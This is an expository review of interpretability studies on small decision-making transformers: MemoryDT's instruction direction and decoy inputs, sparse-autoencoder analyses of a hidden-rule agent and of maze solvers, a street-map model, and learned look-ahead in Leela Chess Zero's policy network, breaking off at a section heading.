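| Instruction | Left target | Right target | A | B | A XOR B | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
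| Ball | Ball | Key | 0 | 1 | 1 | Left |

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing either input changes the correct turn, so a network that plays well has to use both.

No weighted sum can compute XOR. Suppose the score wA + vB + c had to be positive for left and negative for right. The two "left" rows require w + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to w + v + 2c > 0. The two "right" rows require w + v + c < 0 and c < 0, which add up to w + v + 2c < 0, so the four conditions contradict each other. The agent's first view contains both the instruction and the targets, and MemoryDT embeds each view as a weighted sum of its contents. The embedding therefore can't produce the answer by itself, and the layers above it have to combine the two facts.

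On the best route, the agent sees the instruction only in that first view, so it has to retrieve the instruction from its context when it reaches the targets.

### The network and the play it copied

MemoryDT has three layers, a residual stream of 256 numbers, and eight attention heads per layer with 32 numbers each. It has more than a million parameters. Its context holds 26 tokens, or nine steps of three tokens each minus the last action, which the network has to predict. The task tests memory over only a short span, because on the best route the agent chooses its turn at the fifth view, with four steps to spare before the first view drops out of the context.

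Unlike the obstacle network, MemoryDT has layer normalisation, which Bloom regretted needing, so its preferences are no longer a plain sum.

The recorded episodes came from a recurrent-memory agent built for BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with language instructions. Bloom trained it with PPO until it reliably solved the task, then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them at a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest at 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher one makes the choice of action more random. Raising it from 1 to 5 turns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. In the noisier episodes, the agent left its usual path. These episodes included failures, and some showed the agent recovering.

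The recordings also contain some odd actions. MiniGrid allows seven actions, and four of them (pick up, drop, toggle and done) are useless in this task. PPO training gave a small bonus for varied behaviour, and the recorded agent learned to get it by occasionally taking a useless action that barely reduced its task reward. The high temperature made these actions more frequent.

MemoryDT learned to tell successful episodes from failed ones, but not how the return depends on the time taken. The obstacle network had the same weakness.

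### One route and one real decision

Bloom explored the network by hand in the project's app. With a target return of 0.90, the agent walks to the end of the corridor, turns to the matching object and steps forward, with high confidence throughout. With a target of 0, it follows the same route and turns the other way.

The agent's only real decision is which way to turn at the end of the corridor. If Bloom turned it the wrong way there, the network usually kept moving it forward, even though one step earlier its output had favored the other turn.

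At a target return of 0, the network's predictions are much less confident, especially off its usual route, and it gives some probability to useless actions such as "done" and "drop". The training data probably explains this. The recorded agent solved the task reliably at temperature 1, so most of the failures must have come from the noisy episodes, and asking for a return of 0 is close to asking the network to imitate the noisy agent.

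MemoryDT behaves differently in one of the four cases, where the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the target is about 0.9. The network seems uncertain which way to turn. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again to face left of its original direction and collects the reward. Bloom calls this the "look back". In the same layout with a target of 0, the network turns right, towards the wrong object, 88% of the time. Bloom took this as a sign that the network does "know" which turn loses, and described the two behaviours together as an apparent contradiction.

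Part of the contradiction may come from the geometry. A right turn is the first step both towards the ball and of the look back, and three right turns face the agent the same way as one left turn. At a high target, both turns can therefore lead to success, so a near tie between them doesn't show that the network has stopped using the instruction. The geometry doesn't explain why the network looks back in only one of the four cases. The network may have learned this from the recorded agent, but Bloom had not yet made the planned comparison between them.

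### Patching the instruction and the target

Bloom used activation patching on the look-back case to trace how the instruction reaches the decision, measuring the logit for left minus the logit for right at the end of the corridor. With a key as the instruction, the difference was −0.066, almost a tie. With a ball in the first view instead, it was −8.275, a strong preference for right. Patching showed that the information went straight from the token for the first view to the token for the current view, from which the network predicts the action. The attention pattern of one head in the first layer fits this, since later views attended to the first one.

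The return-to-go gave stranger results. As in the obstacle task, the target stays the same throughout an episode, so Bloom changed all the return tokens at once to avoid a sequence unlike anything in training. The left-minus-right difference moved from −0.066 to −5.096. Patching the output of the second layer's MLP recovered 0.87 of that change, while patching the third layer's recovered none. Bloom found this "weird" and suspected an error.

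The account of these experiments also seems to have its targets reversed. It reports a near tie at a target of 0 and a strong preference for right at 0.90, the opposite of the behaviour Bloom describes in the same post. It also calls the right turn at −8.275 a failure, although the instruction was a ball and the ball was on the right. Swapping the target labels would resolve both problems and make the remaining numbers fit. A difference of −5.096 makes right about 163 times as likely as left, so if right has a probability of 88%, left has about 0.5% and the other 11% or so goes to other actions, as one would expect at a target of 0.

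Swapping the labels doesn't explain the two MLP scores, which suggest that the second layer's MLP combines the target with the rest of the evidence. The third MLP's score of zero would make sense if that MLP contributed equally to left and right at both targets, but a single case can't show whether it does.

### How the network represents a view

Patching located the instruction in the token for the first view. To find out how that token represents it, Bloom and Bailey examined the embeddings. With the one-hot encoding, the network has a learned vector of 256 numbers for every combination of a square in the 7 × 7 view with an object, a colour or a door state. The token for a view is the sum of the vectors for everything in it:

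view token = Σ f(column, row, item), over every item present

A green key two squares ahead therefore contributes one vector for "key at that square" and another for "green at that square". Nothing built into the network relates a key on one square to a key on the next, so the network must have learned any such relation in the vectors.

Bloom and Bailey compared the vectors using cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The vectors for a key and a ball on the same square tended to point in opposite directions. A key and a ball can never share a square, so the network can use a single line to represent whether the square holds a key or a ball. Objects that appear together had similar vectors, such as a key at the left target's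 position and a ball at the right target's position.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the key and ball vectors into groups. Bloom and Bailey interpreted the groups by working out where the agent would be standing when it saw an object on each square. In the table, columns and rows count from 0 at the top left of the view, and the agent is always at (3, 6), facing up.

| Squares | What an object there tells the agent |
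|---|---|
| (2, 6) | The instruction, seen from the start |
| (1, 5), (0, 5) | The instruction, seen after an early turn in the corridor |
| (4, 3), (4, 2) | The instruction, seen when looking back |
| (1, 2), (5, 2) | The targets, seen from the start |
| (1, 6), (5, 6) | The targets, seen from the end of the corridor |

The longest vectors mostly belonged to objects that matter in the task. An exception was the vector for a ball at (0, 6), where a ball should appear only if the agent has moved it.

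### Finding the instruction direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component is the direction v of length 1 that maximises

Σₖ (v · (xₖ − x̄))²

where the xₖ are the vectors and x̄ is their average. Each further component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. For a small example, take a key and a ball on each of two squares, with the vectors (2, 1) and (−2, −1) for the first square and (2, −1) and (−2, 1) for the second. The first component is the horizontal direction, with 16 of the 20 units of squared length, or 80% of the variance. Its sign separates the keys from the balls on both squares.

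Bloom and Bailey found a similar pattern in the real vectors for the instruction squares. The first component explained 60% of the variance and separated keys from balls wherever the object stood. They interpreted this component as the network's representation of the instruction. To check how widely the network uses it, they computed its inner product with every key and ball vector and plotted the results on a 7 × 7 map. At many squares where the agent might see the instruction, the values were large, with about the same magnitude but opposite signs for keys and balls.

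The second component brought the total to 85%, but Bloom and Bailey couldn't interpret it convincingly. PCA forces its components to be at right angles, but the network's features need not be.

For the targets, by contrast, the first component of the vectors gave the layout as seen from the start, and the second gave it as seen from the end of the corridor, so the network had no single direction for "the key is on the left". These two components together explained 84% of the variance. Bloom and Bailey found only a faint hint of a shared target feature and suspected that longer training would strengthen it.

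An interpretable first principal component is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose which vectors to analyse and PCA always returns some direction. They tested the component by checking whether they could use it to predict the network's mistakes.

### Decoys and direct edits

If the network reads the instruction from the sum along one direction, then objects on other squares should be able to cancel or reverse the real one's effect. Suppose a key at (2, 6) adds 1 to the sum, and a ball at (0, 5) or at (4, 2) adds −0.9. One decoy ball leaves 0.1, close to no instruction. Two give −0.8, almost the −1 of a real ball at (2, 6). Bloom and Bailey predicted this pattern. The real instruction stayed in place, and no view in the training data had contained such a combination.

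They edited only the first view, then replayed the recorded route to the end of the corridor and measured the left-minus-right difference there. They scored each edit on the patching scale, where 1 means the edit had the same effect as swapping the instruction. They did this for all four combinations of instruction and layout, at target returns of 0 and 0.892, the most an agent can earn.

Two decoys scored 0.80 to 0.90 in most cases and 0.92 at best. They shifted the instruction direction less than a real swap did, which probably explains the shortfall. Single decoys were less predictable, with roughly half the effect of two in about half the cases but almost none in others. With a ball as the instruction, the ball on the left and a target of 0, a decoy key at (0, 5) scored 0.43 and one at (4, 2) only 0.03. A simple sum followed by a linear readout would not produce such a gap.

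The decoy vectors also contain components outside the instruction direction, and the network might have been responding to those. Bloom and Bailey therefore changed the view token along the instruction direction only and plotted the left-minus-right difference against the size of the change. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that changing this one direction is enough to produce the effect. Some curves were nearly straight and others were S-shaped, so different circuits may read the direction in different situations.

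The decoys also worked on a second network, which had a gated MLP and was trained on the same episodes. There they sometimes had a larger effect than a real swap, and the same decoy was again much weaker than its partner. Bloom and Bailey did not find the transfer surprising because the networks are so similar, but it makes it unlikely that the decoys exploited an accident of one training run.

These tests measured one decision on a fixed route, so they don't show what a deceived agent would do next. In the look-back case, for instance, it might turn round, see the real instruction and correct itself.

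Bloom and Bailey conclude that a network can be easy to interpret and still be easy to fool with adversarial inputs, which are designed for that purpose. Some researchers expect more interpretable networks to be harder to fool. MemoryDT is easy both to interpret and to fool because it adds up the evidence for the instruction along one direction. To resist the decoys, it would need a more complicated circuit, such as one that detects when a view contains three instructions.

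### Where the network departs from XOR

MemoryDT mostly computes A XOR B when the target is high and the opposite when it is low, so the target acts as a third input. If C is 0 for a high target and 1 for a low one, the behaviour is roughly A XOR B XOR C, where 1 means left.

The rule fails when the key is on the left, the ball is on the right and the target is 0.892. In that case, reversing the instruction direction doesn't reverse the preferred turn. This is almost certainly the look-back layout, and Bloom's earlier patching results show the same failure. A ball as the instruction gives −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. A key should give a large positive number but gives −0.066. The instruction still has a very large effect on the logits in this layout, but changing it to a key leaves the two turns nearly tied instead of switching the preference to left.

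Much of this apparent failure could come from the measure. A left-minus-right difference counts every right turn as choosing the right-hand target, but in this layout the agent can also turn right to start looking back. Bloom and Bailey did not explain the exception and listed it for future study.

### What they left unfinished

The study explains how MemoryDT represents the instruction and shows that the representation affects its choice. It does not examine any of the computation between the embedding and the logits. No one has published which heads and MLPs combine the instruction with the layout, although Bloom and Bailey planned to. Bloom had also hoped to alter the network's behaviour, for instance by making it look back every time or ignore the target return.

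They also did not determine how the network uses its target return. They mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects separate ranges of the return-to-go, which would fit its poor calibration. The repeated return tokens make this hard to study. At a target of 0, one first-layer head attended from the later return and action tokens back to the third step's return token, although all the return tokens held the same value.

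A reader, Charlie Steiner, doubted that such a small network had much to offer AI safety research. Bloom replied that MemoryDT resembles a language model in its architecture and in its training to predict the next token. Bloom expected the basic method to carry over, with sparse autoencoders replacing the hand-chosen groups of vectors, but warned that editing features directly might become harder if the features of larger models aren't at right angles or don't lie along single directions.

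### Later work

Bloom moved on to sparse autoencoders for language models and the SAELens library. Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem, but nobody seems to have returned to MemoryDT.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward the agent received between them. Under the usual assumptions about partly observed tasks, the older return tokens therefore add no information beyond the observations and the latest target. In MemoryDT they are completely redundant, since every reward before the last step is 0. The argument doesn't cover tasks where rewards carry information, such as the Dark Room with its invisible goal.

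Their network sends only observations and actions through the transformer. The latest target then rescales and shifts the final vector h just before the action is predicted:

output = scale(target) · normalised h + shift(target)

It beat the ordinary decision transformer on simulated running tasks and matched it on the game 2048. Masking attention to the old return tokens, without the new output step, helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the new way of supplying the target. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* also removes the return tokens from the sequence, which shortens it by a third. One of its two designs merges each target into the state before the transformer, and the other applies the targets after the transformer.

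These designs are meant to improve speed and performance, but they could also make agents easier to interpret. Because they apply the target only at the end, a researcher studying the Memory task would know where to look for the reversal between success and failure. Multiplying the "left or right" direction by a negative scale would be enough to produce that reversal.

Other studies look at how such agents represent their situation. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) statistically analyzes the embeddings of Elastic Decision Transformers, which adjust the length of history they use, and compares networks trained with and without an extra signal that rewards exploration. Applying the signal to the embedded states makes the representations more compact, while applying it to the transformer's outputs makes them more nearly perpendicular. *From memories to maps* (2025) is closer to MemoryDT.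 Its transformer gets a set of remembered moves from a grid world and has to find a reward in a new place. Part of the computation happens in the memory tokens, whereas in MemoryDT, patching showed the instruction going straight from the first view to the decision.

The circuit analysis that Bloom and Bailey planned has gone further in DreamerV3, a recurrent agent that learns a model of its environment. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* extracts small subnetworks that store and act on memories and finds that a small share of the original parameters is enough to control the agent's goal-directed behaviour.

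Tools for decision transformers have improved more slowly than tools for language models. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that few options existed, and uses general software to extract and display attention scores. Those scores can't show whether what a head copies changes the action. The DT-Circuits toolkit by sadhumitha-s, which includes an online demo, has broader objectives. They include measuring how much the state, action and return tokens each contribute to the action logits, and finding the smallest set of components that a behaviour needs. These are the two measurements missing for MemoryDT.

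The Memory task is still used as a benchmark. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* includes it among the tests for a transformer with an added recurrent memory, designed for cases where the important observation has dropped out of the context. On the normal route, the instruction always stays in MemoryDT's context, so analyzing the model reveals little about how an agent decides what to keep when it can't keep everything.

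## A rule-guessing agent and maze solvers studied with sparse autoencoders

Bloom expected sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, or features, to replace the hand-chosen groups of vectors in the MemoryDT study. Two groups have since tried them on small transformers that make decisions. One studied an agent that has to work out a hidden rule by trial and error, and only recorded when its features were active. The other studied networks that solve mazes, and also switched features on and off.

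### The Game of Hidden Rules

The game takes place on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. Nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on the board, and the player moves them into the buckets one at a time. A hidden rule determines which moves are accepted. Accepted pieces disappear, and rejected ones stay where they are. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player receives a reward of 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a rejected one.

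In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on two rules. Each episode uses one of the rules, and the agent is not told which.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes to the same bucket under both rules, so a single move that fits one rule is enough to tell which is active.

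The agent's input is a sequence of tokens. Each piece on the board takes five tokens, for its two coordinates, shape, colour and size, and there is a marker at the start and end of the board. A completed attempt adds seven tokens: the two coordinates and the bucket, each preceded by its own marker, and then the game's response. The network receives up to eight past attempts, each with the board as it stood at the time, followed by the current board. It then outputs a piece's x-coordinate, its y-coordinate and the bucket, each conditioned on the choices before it.

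The policy has six layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Training began with episodes from a script that proposed moves and checked them against the game. The network learned to imitate the successful moves, while the failed ones stayed in its input as history. By the end of this stage it picked a square with a piece on it 99.97% of the time but matched the script's bucket only 57.6% of the time. A network that had learned both rules but couldn't tell which was active would score about 50%, so imitation had probably taught it little about using the game's feedback.

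The second stage ran for 10,000 episodes and used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method that resembles PPO without the clipping.

In the example episodes, the trained agent starts with a move that fits rule 2. If rule 2 is active, it keeps following that rule. If rule 1 is active, the game rejects its first move, a triangle into bucket 2, and the agent then correctly puts a triangle into bucket 3 and a star into bucket 1. The weights are frozen by this point, so the switch must come from the history in the input.

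The agent never has to give up reward to gain information in this task, although Tan and colleagues' term for the first move, "probe", suggests that it does. Both rules are equally likely before any feedback, so the best first guess is right half the time and also reveals the rule. An agent that cared only about its next move would play the same way. The agents that Mathew and colleagues trained on other rules had a discount factor of 0.001, so they gave almost no weight to later rewards.

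A perfect player would average one mistake every two episodes, or about 0.056 per piece. Tan and colleagues don't report how close their agent came, and they describe the evidence from its play as qualitative. The task is also an easy version of the game. Mathew and colleagues found that rules that fix the order in which pieces must go were the hardest, especially when they had extra conditions.

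### What the feature scores measure

Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder on saved activations h from the positions where the agent chooses its coordinates and bucket. Their loss adds a third term to the usual two:

loss = ‖D(z) − h‖² + β · Σᵢ zᵢ + α · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here z is the list of feature strengths, D(z) is the reconstruction, ℓ is the agent's action logits and G is a linear layer that predicts those logits from the features. With α = 0.1, the last term pushes the autoencoder to keep information that is relevant to the agent's choice.

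They then scored the features against eight concepts, the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. A feature's precision for a concept is the share of decisions activating the feature that have the concept. At each precision threshold, they took all the features that met it and computed recall, the share of decisions with the concept that activated at least one of these features. The main score is the average recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98.

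| Concepts | Main score | Recall at threshold 0.8 | Precision of the whole group at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The perfect score for buckets doesn't mean that the network has one clean feature per bucket. When any of the selected features for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half the time. This can happen even though every selected feature is at least 80% precise. Suppose the agent chooses bucket 2 in 25 of 100 decisions, and 24 features each fire on five decisions, four of them correct. If the correct firings together cover all 25 decisions and the 24 mistakes all fall on different ones, the group's recall is 1.000 but its precision is only 25 / 49, or 0.51.

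The loss also makes this result more likely, because the bucket is part of the action that the features had to help predict. The autoencoder is large too, with at least 8,720 features for activations of only 256 numbers. With so many features, some that rarely fire will look precise by luck, since a feature that fires once has perfect precision for whatever the agent chose that time. An autoencoder with random, untrained weights would have been a useful comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which such autoencoders performed comparably to trained ones on some standard tests.

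One feature is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This is the rule 2 guess again, with a different shape. Feature 8,720 is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. Both descriptions are based on the 64 decisions where each feature was most active.

Neither the eight concepts nor these two features establish that the network represents the rule itself. The concepts describe the agent's choice, and each of the two features combines one shape with one bucket, whereas a feature for "rule 1 is active" should respond regardless of shape. Tan and colleagues only analysed activations saved from finished episodes and did not alter any features, so their results show which features accompany a choice but not whether any of them causes it.

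### Reading a whole maze from one token

The maze solvers are simpler agents because they learn by imitating solutions and never receive a reward. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), the input lists the maze's connections in random order, each as a pair of neighbouring cells, then gives the start and the target. The network predicts the shortest path cell by cell, and nothing prevents it from outputting a step through a wall.

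The best network, with about 9.6 million parameters, reached the target in 99.2% of new 6 × 6 mazes of the kind it had trained on. But only 84.0% of its routes obeyed the rule against crossing walls, so in at least 15% of the mazes it reached the target by a route that broke this rule.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested whether the network represented the maze by recording the residual stream at the marker that opens the path, the last token before the network's answer. They trained a separate linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether there was a wall. The probes worked best at layer 2, where they reconstructed nearly the whole maze from that single vector. A 6 × 6 maze has 60 possible openings between cells, so the vector encodes about 60 binary values. Some of the accuracy is trivial, since 24 of the 144 probes are for outer walls, which are always there.

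A smaller network trained only on mazes without forks never developed such a clear representation. In the larger network, the probes and maze solving both improved fastest during the same stretch of training. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the network uses the representation. Some of their other networks solved mazes well even though linear probes could not read the maze from them.

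### Switching connections on and off

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether maze solvers use their internal representations. They built new models in TransformerLens and studied the best two, called Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Both have six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They differ mainly in how they represent a token's position. Stan adds a learned vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention scores.

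A semicolon follows each connection in the input. Spies and colleagues noticed that some first-layer heads (three of eight in Stan, all four in Terry) attend from the semicolon back to the two cells just before it. In Stan, these three heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard, with one head mostly handling the "white" cells and the other two the "black" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection contains one of each.

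The heads thus seemed to collect each connection at its semicolon. To find out how the network stores it there, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. They first looked for each connection's features by comparing mazes with and without it, but changing a connection can also change the solution, which activates other features. They then switched to decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. They trained each tree to predict from the features at a semicolon whether the connection before it was a particular one, and took the features the tree relied on as candidates for representing that connection.

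Terry had a single feature for each connection. Stan represented each connection with two features, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same split. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks along probe directions failed, since one direction for a connection would also disturb the shared feature.

Spies and colleagues then edited the features and let the network write out its full path, testing each connection on 200 mazes. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the input has no semicolon of its own. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network's path fitted the altered maze. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature 250, for the connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's path went through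 the wall between them.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded 35% of the time even though the edit left out the general feature, while every removal failed. Removing a connection from a maze without loops splits it in two, so the removal tests started from mazes with an extra connection. These inputs were longer than any in Stan's training, and with its learned position vectors Stan couldn't solve them even before the edit, so the failed removals aren't evidence about its features. Adding a connection as a feature didn't lengthen the input, which is why Stan could handle an extra connection in that form but not as text.

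Terry can handle longer inputs, so its weaker response to removals needs another explanation. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The edits were also unequal, because an addition writes the signal at every semicolon, while a removal in effect deletes it at one. After a removal, the connection's two cells are still in the input, where later layers might read them again. Hiding those cell tokens from later layers as well could help separate the two explanations.

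### A map that the network uses and still gets lost in

The closest follow-up uses the streets of Manhattan instead of mazes. Vafa and colleagues had trained transformers to predict a taxi's turns, and the street map implied by the networks' mistakes was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. They took the average activation at each of about 4,500 intersections and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. Picking the intersection with the nearest average correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

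They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection, added the direction for another intersection one move from the destination, and checked whether the network made the right move from there. It did in 93.0% of 200 test cases, compared with 8.0% with randomly chosen intersections and none without an edit. Probes read the position almost as well, with 98.1% accuracy, but edits along their directions succeeded at most 59.0% of the time. Two methods can read a fact from a network about equally well but differ greatly in how well they find the direction the network uses.

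On trips much longer than those in training, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn despite the map. The directions representing different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakened, another intersection's direction could outweigh it. Strengthening the correct direction after every move cut the share of rides with an illegal turn to 2.7%. The maze solvers that walk through walls may also have a good map that they sometimes fail to apply.

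Like the maze solvers, this network learned from recorded routes and received no reward. The agent in *From memories to maps* sees rewards in its context, and in over 60% of grid-world tests it found a shorter route to the goal than the one it had seen. But its weights also came from imitating correct actions, so none of these navigation studies examines how learning from reward affects a network's map.

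### Why observing a feature isn't enough

Studies of language models show that a feature's meaning can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts when fifteen of them were removed at once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few features both track the input and predictably change the output. Selecting features by their measured effect made steering two to three times as successful.

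People also choose which concepts to probe for, and a network may use different ones. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver that organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, where a human analyst would expect it to do so cell by cell. Probes for single cells could have missed this.

The hidden-rule agent could be tested in the same way as the maze solvers. A researcher would look for a feature that is active throughout rule 1 episodes, switch it on in a rule 2 episode, and let the agent play on. If the feature represents the rule, circles should now go to bucket 0, stars to 1, squares to 2 and triangles to 3. Checking only one shape could mislead, because the right effect differs for each. Hoang and colleagues found similar variation in language models when they removed the same feature in many contexts. Features linked to an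 operation on the context, such as copying or applying a rule, changed the output in widely scattered directions, while features linked to stored facts had more regular effects. The game would also reject every wrong move, and each rejection would enter the agent's history as evidence for rule 2, so the agent might switch back even if the feature does represent rule 1.

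## Look-ahead in the chess network of Leela Chess Zero

Unlike the maze and street networks, which learned by copying routes, the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned from games of self-play. It is strong enough to be a good test of Nanda's question about planning and heuristics. It might choose a move by working out what would happen next, or by applying thousands of learned patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports good evidence of look-ahead in some difficult positions. Later work extended the finding and also found positions where the look-ahead works but the network plays the wrong move.

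### The network without its search

In a real game, Leela's network guides a search through many possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues used only the policy network, without search. It takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Any look-ahead must therefore happen within the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (about 95 million by a later count). A slightly smaller version, playing without search on the website Lichess, reached ratings above 2600, well short of the best humans but far above most amateurs.

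This version learned to match the visit counts from tree searches run by an earlier network, so it trained on that network's games rather than its own.

Each token represents one square of the board, and a move's logit depends only on the final vectors at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

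The network is harder to study because its attention scores include a term that a small extra module computes from the whole board, so a head's QK matrix alone doesn't determine which squares the head attends to. Monroe and colleagues examined a newer form of this term in a related network that predicts human moves. The term changes little between positions but differs almost completely between squares, which suggests that it mostly encodes geometry, such as which squares a rook's move connects. The ordinary part of the score changes much more between positions than between squares, and seems to mark the important pieces. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by working with the attention weights that the network produced.

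### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they picked positions where simple pattern matching should fail. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. In their main example, White's knight moves to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

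They then tried every puzzle on a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. If the small network gave any of the player's winning moves more than 10% probability, they discarded the puzzle as too easy. (Later papers that reuse the code give a limit of 5%.) They also discarded puzzles where the large network gave any of these moves less than 50%, or where the opponent's reply was not fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

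The small network also helped create the altered boards that activation patching needs, one for each puzzle. A big change to the board would disturb the whole network and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. A program therefore generated a few hundred boards per puzzle, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed or one other piece moved. It kept those where the large network's probability for the old winning move fell below 10% while the small network's preference for that move hardly dropped. From these it chose the board that changed the small network's output least. Such a board spoils the winning move for a subtle reason, such as a new pawn guarding the square where the mate would happen. The same method could work for any agent that exists in a strong and a weak version.

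### Patching the square of a future move

The experiment copied activations from the altered board into the run on the real puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage as a drop in the log odds of the winning move, where

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and p is the probability of the move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. A drop of 1.88 takes it to −1.88, which converts back to about 13%. The same drop takes a probability of 90% down to 58%, so log odds make changes comparable across puzzles where the network starts out more or less confident.

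In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two boards differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move (g6 in the example) mattered most, because the network reads out its choice there. In between, the landing square of the third move (h4) stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also patched the most damaging of up to 61 other squares, picked separately for each puzzle, and this lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

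The opponent's reply showed no such effect. This may be because the replies in this set are too obvious to need much computation, or because erasing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's landing square before it can affect the choice of that move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the first move's landing square to the third move's, so the head was copying information from h4 to g6.

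Setting that one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has 360 heads and about 1.5 million attention weights, so an effect this large from a single weight is remarkable. But the effect is this large only in a minority of puzzles, and in the others the network must rely on other routes as well.

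Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In the example, they would block the rook heads from copying information out of h4, except to the rook's present square. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what a rook there would attack. In puzzles with a line longer than three moves, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect.

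### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that a square matters, but it doesn't show that the square holds a particular move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe shaped like the attention score of L12H12. It takes the vector h at the first move's landing square and compares it with the vector at every square y:

score of y = (U · h_y) · (V · h_first)

U and V are learned matrices, and a softmax over the 64 scores gives the probability that the third move lands on y. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from. After layer 12, accuracy reached 92% on puzzles held out from training, compared with 15% for the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the curve they plot is for its landing square.

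The probe can reach 92% accuracy because each puzzle has a forced line that the network is known to play correctly, and because the probe starts from the network's own first move. Even with these advantages, 92% is high for a move two turns away. Together with the patching results, it is strong evidence that the network represents its follow-up move and uses it.

It is harder to tell whether this amounts to planning. A network that had seen enough knight sacrifices on g6 with a rook ready to move to h4 might store "rook to h4" as part of a pattern, without working anything out. The rook heads are evidence against this explanation, because blocking their attention between h4 and the squares a rook there would attack changes the network's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues don't describe the full algorithm and tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network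 searches by comparing several lines.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

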